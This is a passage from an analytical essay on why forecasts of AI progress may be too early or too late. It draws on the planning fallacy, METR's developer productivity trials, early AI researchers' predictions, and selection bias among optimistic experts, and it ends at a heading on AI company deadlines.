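Seymour Papert's July 1966 plan for MIT's Summer Vision Project was more specific. A group of summer workers would build a significant part of a system that could see. Papert chose the task partly because it could be divided into pieces that people could work on separately. In July the system was to pick out simple objects, such as balls and bricks, from a plain background. In August it was to handle objects such as tools and cups in more complicated scenes. The final goal was to name the objects. Computers could not reliably name everyday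 objects in ordinary photographs until the 2010s.

Papert's plan resembles those the students described in Buehler and colleagues' experiments. Each step follows sensibly from the one before, and nothing in the list suggests that any step might take decades. Dividing the work into parts didn't help, because nobody knew how hard the parts were.

Neither plan is a clear example of the planning fallacy, since nobody had built such machines before and the planners had no record of similar projects to ignore. They could have compared their projects with other ambitious research, but it isn't obvious which research to choose. A grant proposal, like a company's announced release date, also has to persuade someone. And people remember these two plans because they turned out so badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often early AI researchers misjudged what they could do in a summer.

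### Developers and their AI tools

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested time forecasts much more carefully in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to be done with AI allowed or forbidden. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each, and reported how long they had worked. The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, and offered them money for accuracy.

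| | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Measured change | 19% more |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |

On these figures, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it. The developers had expected it to take 76 minutes and later believed it had taken 80. The forecasts and the measured change concern time, but the last row is only self-assessment, and it had the direction of the effect wrong.

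The developers may have failed to notice the slowdown, even after weeks of using the tools, because each did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and so could not compare the two times. Some of them also said that working with AI took less effort, and it is easy to assume that easier work is faster. The mistake may also have lost them time, since they were free to ignore the AI whenever it didn't help, and a developer who had noticed the slowdown could have stopped using it.

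The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. Their error was in judging the effect of the AI tools. The trial is weak evidence for the planning fallacy in the strict sense of ignoring past experience, because fewer than half of the developers had used the main tool before and so they had little experience to ignore.

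The outside experts, who were furthest from the work, made the least accurate forecasts. Both groups expected much larger time savings than the developers did, and the machine learning experts, who presumably knew the most about AI, did no better than the economists. If closeness to the work had caused the optimism, the developers should have been the most optimistic group. The comparison isn't perfect, because the developers forecast each task separately while the experts gave a single number for the whole trial.

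The 19 percent figure is long out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, on large projects that they already knew extremely well. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced completion times by 18 percent for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. For the new developers, it estimates a 4 percent reduction, with an interval from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase, so both intervals include no change.

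METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than these numbers indicate, because its method had become unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially after METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers METR surveyed said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The trial lost many of the people and tasks with the highest expected gains, so it can't show whether those expectations were right. Other developers ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR is considering new designs, including shorter, better-paid experiments and trials in which each developer works either entirely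 with AI or entirely without it.

Much of the newer evidence is self-assessment. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers and researchers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median reported gains in the value of their work were smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording, and respondents expected the gain to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, possibly because they knew about the first trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

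Engineers can also predict coding speed correctly and still misjudge how long a project will take. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms and found that AI tools made coding more productive, but that the firms' software output rose by less. With AI agents, the extra code piled up in review, where colleagues took longer to check it and sent more of it back. A team that bases its release date on how fast it now writes code will probably set the date too early.

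### Picking the experiment that will work

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, could predict which research ideas would work better. The researchers read descriptions of two competing methods from the same published paper, such as two ways of improving a model's reasoning, and predicted which had done better on a set of standard tests. Five researchers judged each of five topics, covering 45 pairs in all. They all knew the topic they judged, and 68 percent had published on it. They were predicting success in their own specialty, but for other people's projects, and they did not predict how long the work would take.

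The majority of the five researchers was right on 48.9 percent of the pairs, slightly worse than chance. The best researcher on each topic reached 60 percent, but Wen and colleagues identified the best after seeing the scores, so luck accounts for some of that. The researchers also didn't share much of a common view. They agreed with their group's majority 75 percent of the time, compared with the 69 percent expected if all five had guessed at random.

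The test had only 45 pairs, and guessing on that many will often score anywhere from 35 to 65 percent, so the researchers may have had some skill that didn't show. Wen and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult pairs, and the researchers spent about nine minutes on each. All the methods came from published papers, so the test left out ideas that fail so badly that nobody writes them up, and those may be easier to spot. Researchers know far more about their own projects, but they also want them to work, and it is hard to say whether the knowledge or the desire would affect their forecasts more.

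A language model trained on past results did better. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It got 64.4 percent of the same 45 pairs right, and 77 percent of their full set of 1,585. Without the training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time did about as well as chance, even when they could read the same papers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar effect with 11,488 pairs, where small models trained on past outcomes beat much larger ones. Knowing the field was apparently not enough for either the models or the researchers to forecast well. The trained models had learned from thousands of pairs with known winners, while a researcher sees far fewer results and seldom writes down a forecast before seeing them.

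## Whether a bias about projects carries over to a whole field

People who distrust AI researchers' dates for AI often reason roughly as follows:

1. People underestimate how long their own projects will take.
2. An AI researcher who forecasts AI is doing much the same thing as someone forecasting their own project.
3. Therefore AI researchers' forecasts of AI are too early.

There is good evidence that people underestimate their own projects, although Jørgensen found no general tendency to do so for software that companies develop in-house. It is less clear that forecasting a field is much the same as forecasting a project. In the experiments with theses, tax returns and clinical trials, no one forecast a field, so that claim needs other support.

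### How a field differs from a project

The students in Buehler and colleagues' experiments seem to have imagined a plan and predicted the day it would end. AI as a whole has no such plan. A researcher asked when machines will do all human work may picture their own approach growing until it succeeds, and their forecast should then show the usual optimism about plans. But they may just as well think of how fast the field has moved lately or what colleagues expect, and then an error that comes from imagining a plan can't affect their forecast.

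A researcher who expects human-level AI in 2040 has less reason to assume that extra effort will make up for delays than a student who has promised an essay by Friday. The student can stay up on Thursday night to finish, but the researcher can do very little to make human-level AI arrive on time.

A field can also grow many times over before it reaches its goal. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation, estimated in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) that the equivalent of no more than about three people worked on it full-time in 1952, on little more than ten thousand dollars a year. By the end of 1958 there were between 200 and 250, spending three million dollars a year. Kahneman's curriculum committee had no reason to expect its budget to grow three hundredfold. Anyone who had extrapolated from the work of three people in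 1952 should, other things being equal, have predicted too late a date.

The goal is also often vague. A thesis is finished when the student hands it in, but people can argue for years about whether a machine is intelligent. Some forecasts that look far too early may have been about something easier than later readers assume.

### Necessary steps and alternative routes

Kahneman and Tversky's point about how small risks add up applies to any project that requires several steps. If a project has ten independent steps, each 90 percent likely to be on time, the chance that all ten will be on time is only about 35 percent. Planners who overlook this predict completion dates that are too early.

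Suppose five laboratories each try a different route to the same goal, and each has a 20 percent chance of reaching it by some date. The field succeeds if any of them does. If the routes are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the chance of at least one success is about 67 percent. A forecaster who looks at the routes one at a time will see that each is likely to fail, wrongly conclude that the field will fail too, and name a date that is too late.

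*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people overestimated the chance that several events would all happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. Participants chose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag, putting each marble back before the next draw. Most preferred a bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, a 48 percent chance, to a bet on drawing red once from a bag that was half red. But they preferred the half-red bag to a bet on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10 percent red, a 52 percent chance. People seem to start from the chance of a single draw and adjust it too little. In a passage that the website Farnam Street reprints, Tversky and Kahneman conclude that overestimating the chance that every step will go right makes people too optimistic about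 whether a plan will succeed or finish on time. They also conclude that people underestimate the risk of a breakdown in a complex system, such as a nuclear reactor, where the failure of any essential part is enough. The same arithmetic applies to the chance that at least one of several rival laboratories will succeed.

A field can have both structures at once. If five independent laboratories each follow a ten-step plan like the one above, each has a 35 percent chance of finishing on time, but there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will. A researcher who overlooks how the risks add up might give their own laboratory a 90 percent chance, which is far too high for the laboratory but happens to be about right for the field.

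Real steps and routes are seldom independent. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a funding cut that delays every step, and the other risks are small enough that each step is still 90 percent likely to be on time. The chance that all ten are on time rises to 55 percent, because delays now tend to happen together. Now suppose all five routes need the same missing idea, which someone has a 40 percent chance of finding. If it is found, each route has a 50 percent chance of working. Each route still has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 39 percent.

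| | Independent | Shared cause, as in the examples | All succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten steps on time | 35% | 55% | 90% |
| At least one of five routes works | 67% | 39% | 20% |

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued in effect that AI work on game playing, problem solving and translation all faced the same obstacle at the time. He thought the difficulties in each came from the need to recognize patterns, which nobody knew how to make a machine do flexibly. If he was right, anyone who counted the three as separate chances of a breakthrough was too optimistic.

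Having several routes to a vaccine probably helped in the case of COVID-19. *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* compares what experts and ordinary people in the United States and Canada expected in the summer of 2020. On average both groups were too pessimistic, and regulators approved the first vaccines that December. Manufacturers were trying several designs, and governments were paying to speed up the work. This is only one event, and the experts may simply have been thinking of how long earlier vaccines took. Still, the result is very different from what Benjamin and colleagues found when they asked investigators about their own clinical trials, which mostly finished later than the investigators expected.

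### Simon's and Minsky's forecasts

Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky made two of the forecasts most often quoted as evidence of AI researchers' optimism. Simon wrote in a 1965 book that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Both are forecasts about the field, since neither man said who would build the machines. Both were also much too early. Simon's date passed in 1985, and Minsky's passed in the 1990s if a generation is 25 or 30 years.

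Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, dates Simon's sentence to 1960. He notes that Simon expected people to keep some kinds of work, such as driving earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, and therefore doubts that Simon was forecasting anything like HLMI. His doubt is fair in one respect, because HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than people as well as able to do the work. But Simon expected people to keep some work because of comparative advantage, which means they keep the jobs in which machines outdo them least. This can hold even if machines can do every job. Simon treated what was technically possible separately from what would be profitable, and he was wrong about the former.

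Simon's forecast about chess is easier to score. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. This was also a forecast about the field, but Simon was working on a chess program of his own with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw. According to Dreyfus, it lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. The first computer to beat the reigning world champion in a match was IBM's, in 1997. Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program that proved theorems in geometry, predicted in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years, but they were not. Both men had worked on programs closely related to their forecasts, and both expected success too soon, which fits the transfer argument. But Dreyfus was collecting failed predictions, so his examples can't show how common such errors were.

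Simon and Minsky may not have been typical either. Muehlhauser notes that most early AI publications contain no forecast of human-level machines, and that optimists may have been more inclined to write down their forecasts. Claude Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists working in or near the field, 27 percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later. By then several well-known projects had disappointed, so we can't infer from the survey what the same people would have answered in 1960.

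Another famous quotation probably shouldn't count as evidence. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quotes Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article, which calls Alan Turing "Ronald", is unreliable.

### A first step mistaken for steady progress

According to Bar-Hillel, researchers in the first years of machine translation solved many problems quite easily, and their programs produced rough translations that an expert reader could make sense of. Many researchers therefore came to feel that a working system was very close. But the problems they had solved were the simplest, and the "few" that remained were very hard.

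Suppose a team solves 80 of 100 problems in two years. At that rate, it will solve the other 20 in six months. But if each of those takes twenty times as long as the earlier ones, the team will need ten more years. The team could measure its progress accurately and still be wrong about when it will finish.

Bar-Hillel later extended the point to AI in general, in a talk that Dreyfus quotes in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). He said that getting a computer to do something a little is a much smaller step than getting it from there to doing it well. Dreyfus calls overlooking this difference the first-step fallacy. Newell, Shaw and Simon come close to committing it in a 1958 paper, where they write that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would be needed to fulfil their predictions.

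Dreyfus thought Bar-Hillel was "too generous" in assuming that the first steps led towards the goal. In his 1965 report, Dreyfus had compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree and claims progress towards the moon. Bar-Hillel's criticism implies that the researchers have the date wrong but may eventually reach the goal through more work of the same kind, whereas Dreyfus's implies that no date would be correct, because that kind of work will never get there.

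Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of the 1960s, which relied on facts and rules that people wrote by hand. The systems that eventually learned to hold a conversation learned from huge amounts of text. He was less right to say in 1965 that significant progress in the harder areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", since those systems run on digital computers. Muehlhauser, who finds the report impressive, thinks that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the time. Even so, showing that one method will fail tells us little about when the field will succeed with a different one.

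Bar-Hillel was no better at forecasting the whole field. He had seen why his colleagues' forecasts were too early, but he believed he had almost proved that fully automatic, high-quality translation would never be possible. Computers now produce it for many kinds of text.

The first-step fallacy resembles the planning fallacy. Both lead forecasters to predict dates that are too early, and both can come from focusing on the current work instead of on how similar work turned out. But the planning fallacy also requires the forecaster to know of a record of overruns, and in 1957 AI was too new for Simon to have one.

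Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the researchers who proposed the Dartmouth workshop were implicitly taking an outside view, but with the wrong reference class. These researchers had a record of turning complicated problems into simple models that worked, and the new problems looked similar.

People can also commit the first-step fallacy about work that isn't theirs. Dreyfus describes how W. Ross Ashby, a leading figure in the field, praised Gelernter's program for finding a geometry proof that Ashby said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The proof was already known from Pappus, who lived around the year 300. Ashby hadn't written the program, so absorption in his own plan can't explain his enthusiasm.

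The two errors may also differ in how well people learn from them. Students still underestimate how long their assignments will take after years of finishing late. Muehlhauser concludes that after about 1973 few experts talked about human-level AI as something that might arrive fairly soon, partly because the earlier optimism had failed so clearly. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. This suggests that researchers learned from the failed forecasts, although some may have kept expecting human-level AI soon and stopped saying so in print.

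Minsky's optimism in the late 1960s is closer to the planning fallacy. He knew by then that translation and theorem proving had progressed much less than people had hoped. In a passage Dreyfus quotes, he blamed this on premature attempts to handle complex formalisms without representing what they meant, a fault his own students were trying to correct. Like an academic who blames his in-laws for a lost weekend of work, he may have been right about the cause, but his explanation made the failure look like a one-off.

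### What the transfer would require

The planning fallacy carries over to forecasts of AI only if researchers predict the field's progress by imagining their own approach succeeding, as Simon may have done with chess. They must also know of earlier forecasts whose dates proved too early, and disregard them. Researchers could hardly have done this in 1957, but they have been able to since about 1970.

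Even then, the error would make forecasts of the field too early only if there were few routes to the goal or the routes shared the same obstacles. Otherwise, one laboratory's success could make up for delays at another.

Researchers would also have to know roughly what work remains. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish grind, where people can be confident that enough hard work will reach the goal, from insight, where they need an idea that nobody has had yet. They think people can usually predict grind quite well and insight very badly. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the nineteenth century, and nobody in 2014 could have said when they would succeed. A researcher who is waiting for an idea has no plan to be too optimistic about, and could easily give a date that is too late.

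## Optimists who enter the field and experts who rate themselves highest

Forecasts from inside a field can be too early even if nobody in it misjudges how long a plan will take. People choose what to work on, and someone who expects machines to match human intelligence in fifteen years has more reason to go into AI than someone who expects it to take two centuries. The field may then fill with people who expected fast progress before they joined.

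AI Impacts argues in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that the tendency of optimists to enter the field probably makes researchers' forecasts of human-level AI too early, by something like decades. A person's forecast depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as their general optimism and their view of the history of technology. If optimists are more likely to join the field, its members will on average give earlier dates than randomly chosen people would if they learned as much about AI. The effect should be stronger among researchers who work directly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can handle about as wide a range of problems as people can, because few people would choose that specialty if they thought it was hopeless.

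This can happen even if every researcher's view is sensible. The error arises only when someone treats the average of those views as the average view of all well-informed people.

### How far selection could move the average

Suppose people's views of when human-level AI will arrive follow a normal distribution around 2060, with a standard deviation of 20 years, and the 30 percent with the earliest views go into AI. Everyone in the field then expects human-level AI by about 2050. The average of the lowest 30 percent of a normal distribution is 1.16 standard deviations below the overall average, or about 23 years here, so the field's average date is about 2037 even though nobody has changed their mind.

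The people who stay out now give an average forecast of about 2070. Anyone who surveys both groups will find a gap of 33 years, although the field differs from the whole population by only 23. The other 10 years arise because the optimists have left the outside group, which makes its average later.

No real field selects its members this strictly. People also go into AI because they like mathematics or because it pays well. Suppose instead that the people most inclined towards AI work enter the field, and that this inclination is also normally distributed but only partly correlated with expecting AI soon. The shift is then the figure under strict selection multiplied by the correlation.

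| Correlation between wanting to work on AI and expecting it soon | Shift if 30% enter | Shift if 1% enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (strict selection) | 23 years | 53 years |
| 0.5 | 12 years | 27 years |
| 0.3 | 7 years | 16 years |
| 0 | None | None |

A weak correlation shifts the average a lot if the group is small, because a small group can consist almost entirely of unusual people. This is another reason to expect a larger shift among AGI researchers than among AI researchers as a whole.

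The example leaves out what people learn after they join the field. If researchers base half of their forecast on evidence that points to 2060, the shift of 23 years falls to about 12. The example also doesn't show whether 2060 was a good forecast. If human-level AI arrives in 2037, the field's average forecast will have been right, and the average forecast outside the field will have been too late.

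AI Impacts limits its argument to forecasts that rest on personal judgment. A forecaster's temperament has less influence on the answer when they follow an explicit procedure that others can check for bias. But most forecasts of human-level AI have depended heavily on judgment.

### AGI researchers and everyone else

The main evidence comes from a collection of public predictions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, commissioned before 2012. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes an edited version with 65 predictions, down from 95. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results that the original had counted as single predictions, and predictions that the same person had repeated within ten years, and it added a few that were missing. For each prediction, it estimated when the person seemed to think human-level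 AI would become more likely than not.

| Who made the prediction (since 2000) | Predictions | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 |

AGI researchers expected human-level AI 18 years earlier than other AI researchers did, who in turn expected it 50 years earlier than people outside the field. Optimists choosing to enter the field would produce this order. The six futurists presumably knew less about the technology than AI researchers did but gave much earlier dates. Perhaps enthusiasm affects forecasts more than technical knowledge does, though six people are too few to establish that.

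The other groups are small too, and AI Impacts sorted people into them by their apparent activities. The predictions span at least 12 years, and AI Impacts did not check whether the AGI researchers made theirs earlier than the other groups did. Someone who said "in thirty years" in 2001 gave an earlier date than someone who said the same in 2011, without being more optimistic. The recorded dates can also be much later than the ones people had in mind. If someone remarks that AI will obviously exist by the year 3000, the dataset records 3000, even if that person expects it in 2040.

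*Group Differences in AI Predictions*, by AI Impacts, found that the most optimistic AGI researchers predicted human-level AI only about five years earlier than the most optimistic AI researchers, but at the pessimistic end the gap was at least sixty years. This fits selection fairly well, because people who expect AGI in the twenty-second century have little reason to spend their careers on it. But a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, apparently found little difference between people in computer science and people elsewhere in academia. Selection may be strong in a specialty devoted to AGI and weak in computer science, which people can enter without any opinion about human-level AI.

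Selection distorts published forecasts much more because surveyors don't approach each group in proportion to its size. AI Impacts found that 80 percent of the surveys it had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those at AGI researchers specifically.

### A comparison that used the wrong column

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reached a different conclusion in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, a well-known analysis of the original MIRI collection. They reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single date and compared what they took to be 62 predictions by experts with 33 by non-experts. AI was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the expert predictions (34 percent) and 13 of the others (39 percent). The two sets looked almost identical, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nothing in the data suggested experts added any value. If that were right, it would be evidence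 against an effect of either selection or expertise, since either should make experts' dates differ from non-experts'.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the spreadsheet had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert, but it did have one for predictions that rested on "expert authority". That column had 62 entries and seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Experts who offered an argument were therefore counted as non-experts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec were in both groups because they had given reasons only sometimes. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made the error.

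Armstrong then compared the four groups that AI Impacts had used.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These groups' forecasts differ, so the claim that experts and non-experts make the same predictions no longer has much support. The figures also suggest that selection into AI as a whole was far from strict. Nearly a quarter of the AI researchers outside AGI expected to wait more than 75 years, and strict selection would have kept them out.

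Outside the last group, dates 10 to 25 years ahead were still unusually common. Armstrong and Sotala discuss one possible explanation, that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work seem important but is unlikely to be proved wrong during the researcher's career. If researchers did choose dates this way, their forecasts would be too early whenever the real wait was longer than twenty years, whatever they believed when they entered the field.

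### People who volunteer a date

The MIRI collection consists mostly of predictions that people chose to make in public. Optimists may be more willing to do that, which would be a further selection effect.

The 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists gives some idea of what the quieter researchers thought. They were much less hopeful than Simon or Minsky. Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, published the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), but only as a graph. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) printed a table, apparently from the same poll, in *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*. It lists 63 people's estimates of how long it would be until a machine had adult human intelligence.

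| Years from 1972 | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 20 |
| More than 50 | 26 |

The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Respondents seem to have had only five options, so someone who thought 35 years was about right had to choose between 20 and 50.

*Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short post that Armstrong wrote on Sotala's behalf, sorts the volunteered predictions into the same five categories as these answers and compares the two. The people in the poll were clearly more pessimistic. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the MIRI dataset contains only eleven other predictions from before 1980. Early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism is therefore based on far fewer people than answered this poll, although the six earliest predictions in the dataset all put AI less than 30 years away.

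Michie's article gives almost no detail about how the poll was done, and AI Impacts could not tell whether Michie ran it himself. Whoever ran it may have asked people they knew. Michie gave the answers little weight, writing that there was no objective basis for forecasting machine intelligence and that one could only record "samples of subjective opinion".

The 17 people who said 20 years or less were much too early. The 20 who said 50 years were also too early, since no machine had the intelligence of an adult human in 2022, but perhaps not by much. The 26 who chose "more than 50" were right, although that answer covers predictions of both 2030 and 2500, and the later date may prove far too late. This is a respectable result for a field with a reputation for foolish predictions.

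AI Impacts also compared seven more recent surveys with public statements by similar people. In about half the surveys, the predicted dates were later than those in the statements, and in the rest they were roughly the same. AI Impacts puts the typical difference at around ten years. The true difference may be larger, because survey respondents say when they expect AI, while people making public statements may only give a date by which they are sure it will have arrived.

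A good survey can reduce the bias from letting people volunteer, but it can't correct for selection into the field. For their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues checked whether some groups of researchers had been more willing than others to take part. This check compares only people who have already published on AI, so it can't show how they differ from people who chose other work.

### Experts who rate themselves highest

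Selection also occurs outside AI. *TAF L4 Forecasting Methods* (2010), a set of lecture slides from Delft University of Technology, warns that experts are too positive about their own areas and gives self-selection in nuclear fusion as an example. Researchers can look for the same pattern across many technologies in the large Delphi surveys that governments have run. In a Delphi survey, experts answer the same questions in several rounds. After each round they see a summary of everyone's anonymous answers and can revise their own.

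*Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) uses the German Technology Delphi of 1993 and the Austrian one of 1998, in which respondents rated their own knowledge of each topic. The more people thought they knew about an innovation, the more optimistic they were about it. Among those with the highest ratings, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or government, especially about the innovation's chances of being achieved, its novelty, and their country's ability to lead in exploiting it. People in business may have commercial reasons to be optimistic, but academics who rated themselves highly were optimistic too.

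Tichy blames the experts' optimism on their involvement in the work, and says they underestimate how hard it is to turn an idea into a product and get people to use it. This is close to the planning fallacy, but the surveys can't show that the involvement came before the optimism. Engineers who were already hopeful about a technology may have chosen to work on it, learned a lot about it, and then truthfully rated their knowledge as high.

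The optimism was strongest for the least pioneering innovations and for organizational ones, such as new ways of running a business. It is therefore risky to apply the result to human-level AI, which would be highly pioneering. HLMI forecasts are also about when the technology will be feasible, so overlooking how slowly companies adopt new tools should not make them wrong.

Tichy's optimists are optimistic compared with respondents who claimed to know less, and AI Impacts likewise calls AGI researchers optimistic because they forecast earlier dates than other people. Neither comparison shows that anyone was wrong. If the top experts expected an innovation in 2005, everyone else expected it in 2010, and it arrived in 2004, the experts' forecast was one year too late and everyone else's was six years too late.

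Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019), in *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, compared an earlier forecasting exercise on medical devices with what had happened five years later. They found false positives, where experts expected something that did not happen, and false negatives, where experts missed something that did. Apreda and colleagues attribute both to biases in how the experts thought and what they wanted, including a failure to separate what a device is for from how current devices work. An expert used to one way of solving a problem may overrate its prospects and miss a different way that does the same job. The same expert could then expect some technologies too early and others too late, which selection for optimism can't explain.

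Wanting something can also change how likely people think it is. *Desirability bias in foresight* covers six Delphi studies in which participants gave higher probabilities to developments they wanted than to ones they felt neutral about, and lower probabilities to ones they didn't want. Further rounds reduced the effect but did not always remove it. If people go into AI because they hope for it, this bias could lead them to forecast early dates even if they had no particular expectations when they joined.

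There is little evidence for one version of this idea, the "Maes-Garreau law," which holds that people predict AI will arrive around the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala compared 55 predictions with the forecasters' life expectancies and found only 12 within five years of the expected death. If researchers were counting on AI to save them, the older ones should also have predicted shorter waits, but in AI Impacts' version of the data, the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

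### Do insiders expect AI sooner because they know more?

AGI researchers may instead expect AI sooner because they work on the problem every day and have seen things that other people haven't. AI Impacts accepts that this is hard to rule out.

Experts can predict outcomes better than laypeople. Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, asked 127 professional economists and 6,200 German households to predict the results of a large behavioral experiment on education policy. The economists were far more accurate about both average outcomes and the effects of the treatments. But economists have read about many similar experiments, while no AI researcher has seen human-level AI arrive. Expertise also did not help the economists and machine learning experts who forecast the result of METR's first trial.

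Knowledge of AI doesn't seem to settle when AGI will arrive either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* observes that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often disagree widely about timelines. Something other than the data must explain much of that disagreement, quite possibly what they believed before they entered the field.

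However, the AGI researchers' median of 2033 looks much less unusual than it once did. According to the same work, by early 2026 prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s. Definitions of AGI differ, and these forecasts may be wrong too. But if they are roughly right, so was the group that seemed most obviously selected for optimism, and the outsiders' forecast of 2101 was too late by most of a century.

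AI Impacts suggests that selection bias is probably no larger than the gaps between the groups' forecasts, which would limit it to about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. This holds only if nothing else makes AGI researchers' dates later. If selection made their dates 30 years too early, but they learned how hard the problem is by working on it and moved their dates 10 years later, the gap would be 20 years and would understate the bias by 10.

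The best way to separate knowledge from selection would be to question the same people before and after they choose a field. Students could give a date for human-level AI before they specialize and another five years later. With the figures from the invented example, the two explanations predict very different results.

| | Future AI researchers, before | Same people, after | Everyone else, before | Same people, after |
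|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 2037 | 2037 | 2070 | 2070 |
| Knowledge only | 2060 | 2037 | 2060 | 2060 |

Both explanations predict that, after five years, AI researchers will say 2037, so a survey of working researchers can't tell them apart. The study would have to track people who leave AI, since a field can also become more optimistic when its pessimists quit. And if researchers did move to earlier dates, they might have adopted those dates from colleagues without learning anything about the technology.

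Researchers could partly address this by paying randomly chosen people to study AI for several months and seeing whether their forecast dates moved towards those of insiders. This would come close to AI Impacts' own standard of comparison, a random person who becomes well informed. But a few months of reading can't replace years in a laboratory, and the choice of reading could easily determine the result.

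Scoring forecasts of narrower milestones would also help separate selection from expertise. Selection alone would lead insiders to give earlier dates but not to predict the order of the milestones any better, whereas real knowledge should improve the predicted order. Surveys could also ask insiders about technologies they know nothing about. If AGI researchers also gave earlier dates than their colleagues for fusion power and a cure for baldness, their AI dates would seem to reflect temperament more than expertise.

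## Deadlines that AI companies and their leaders set for themselves

If the planning fallacy affects any forecasts of AI, it should affect those that the heads of AI companies make about what their companies will build and by when. These forecasts resemble a student's prediction of when they will finish an essay more closely than survey answers do, because the head of a company directs the work, sees results that outsiders don't, and can move people and computers to whatever is running late.

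Company leaders also have reasons the students lacked for naming an early date. Investors, customers and job applicants are listening, and a rival may be about to announce its own date. A "goal" also isn't always a forecast. A manager may set a date that the team has only a one-in-three chance of meeting, because it will make people work harder, and missing that date wouldn't mean the manager had misjudged anything.

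### Ninety percent of whose code?

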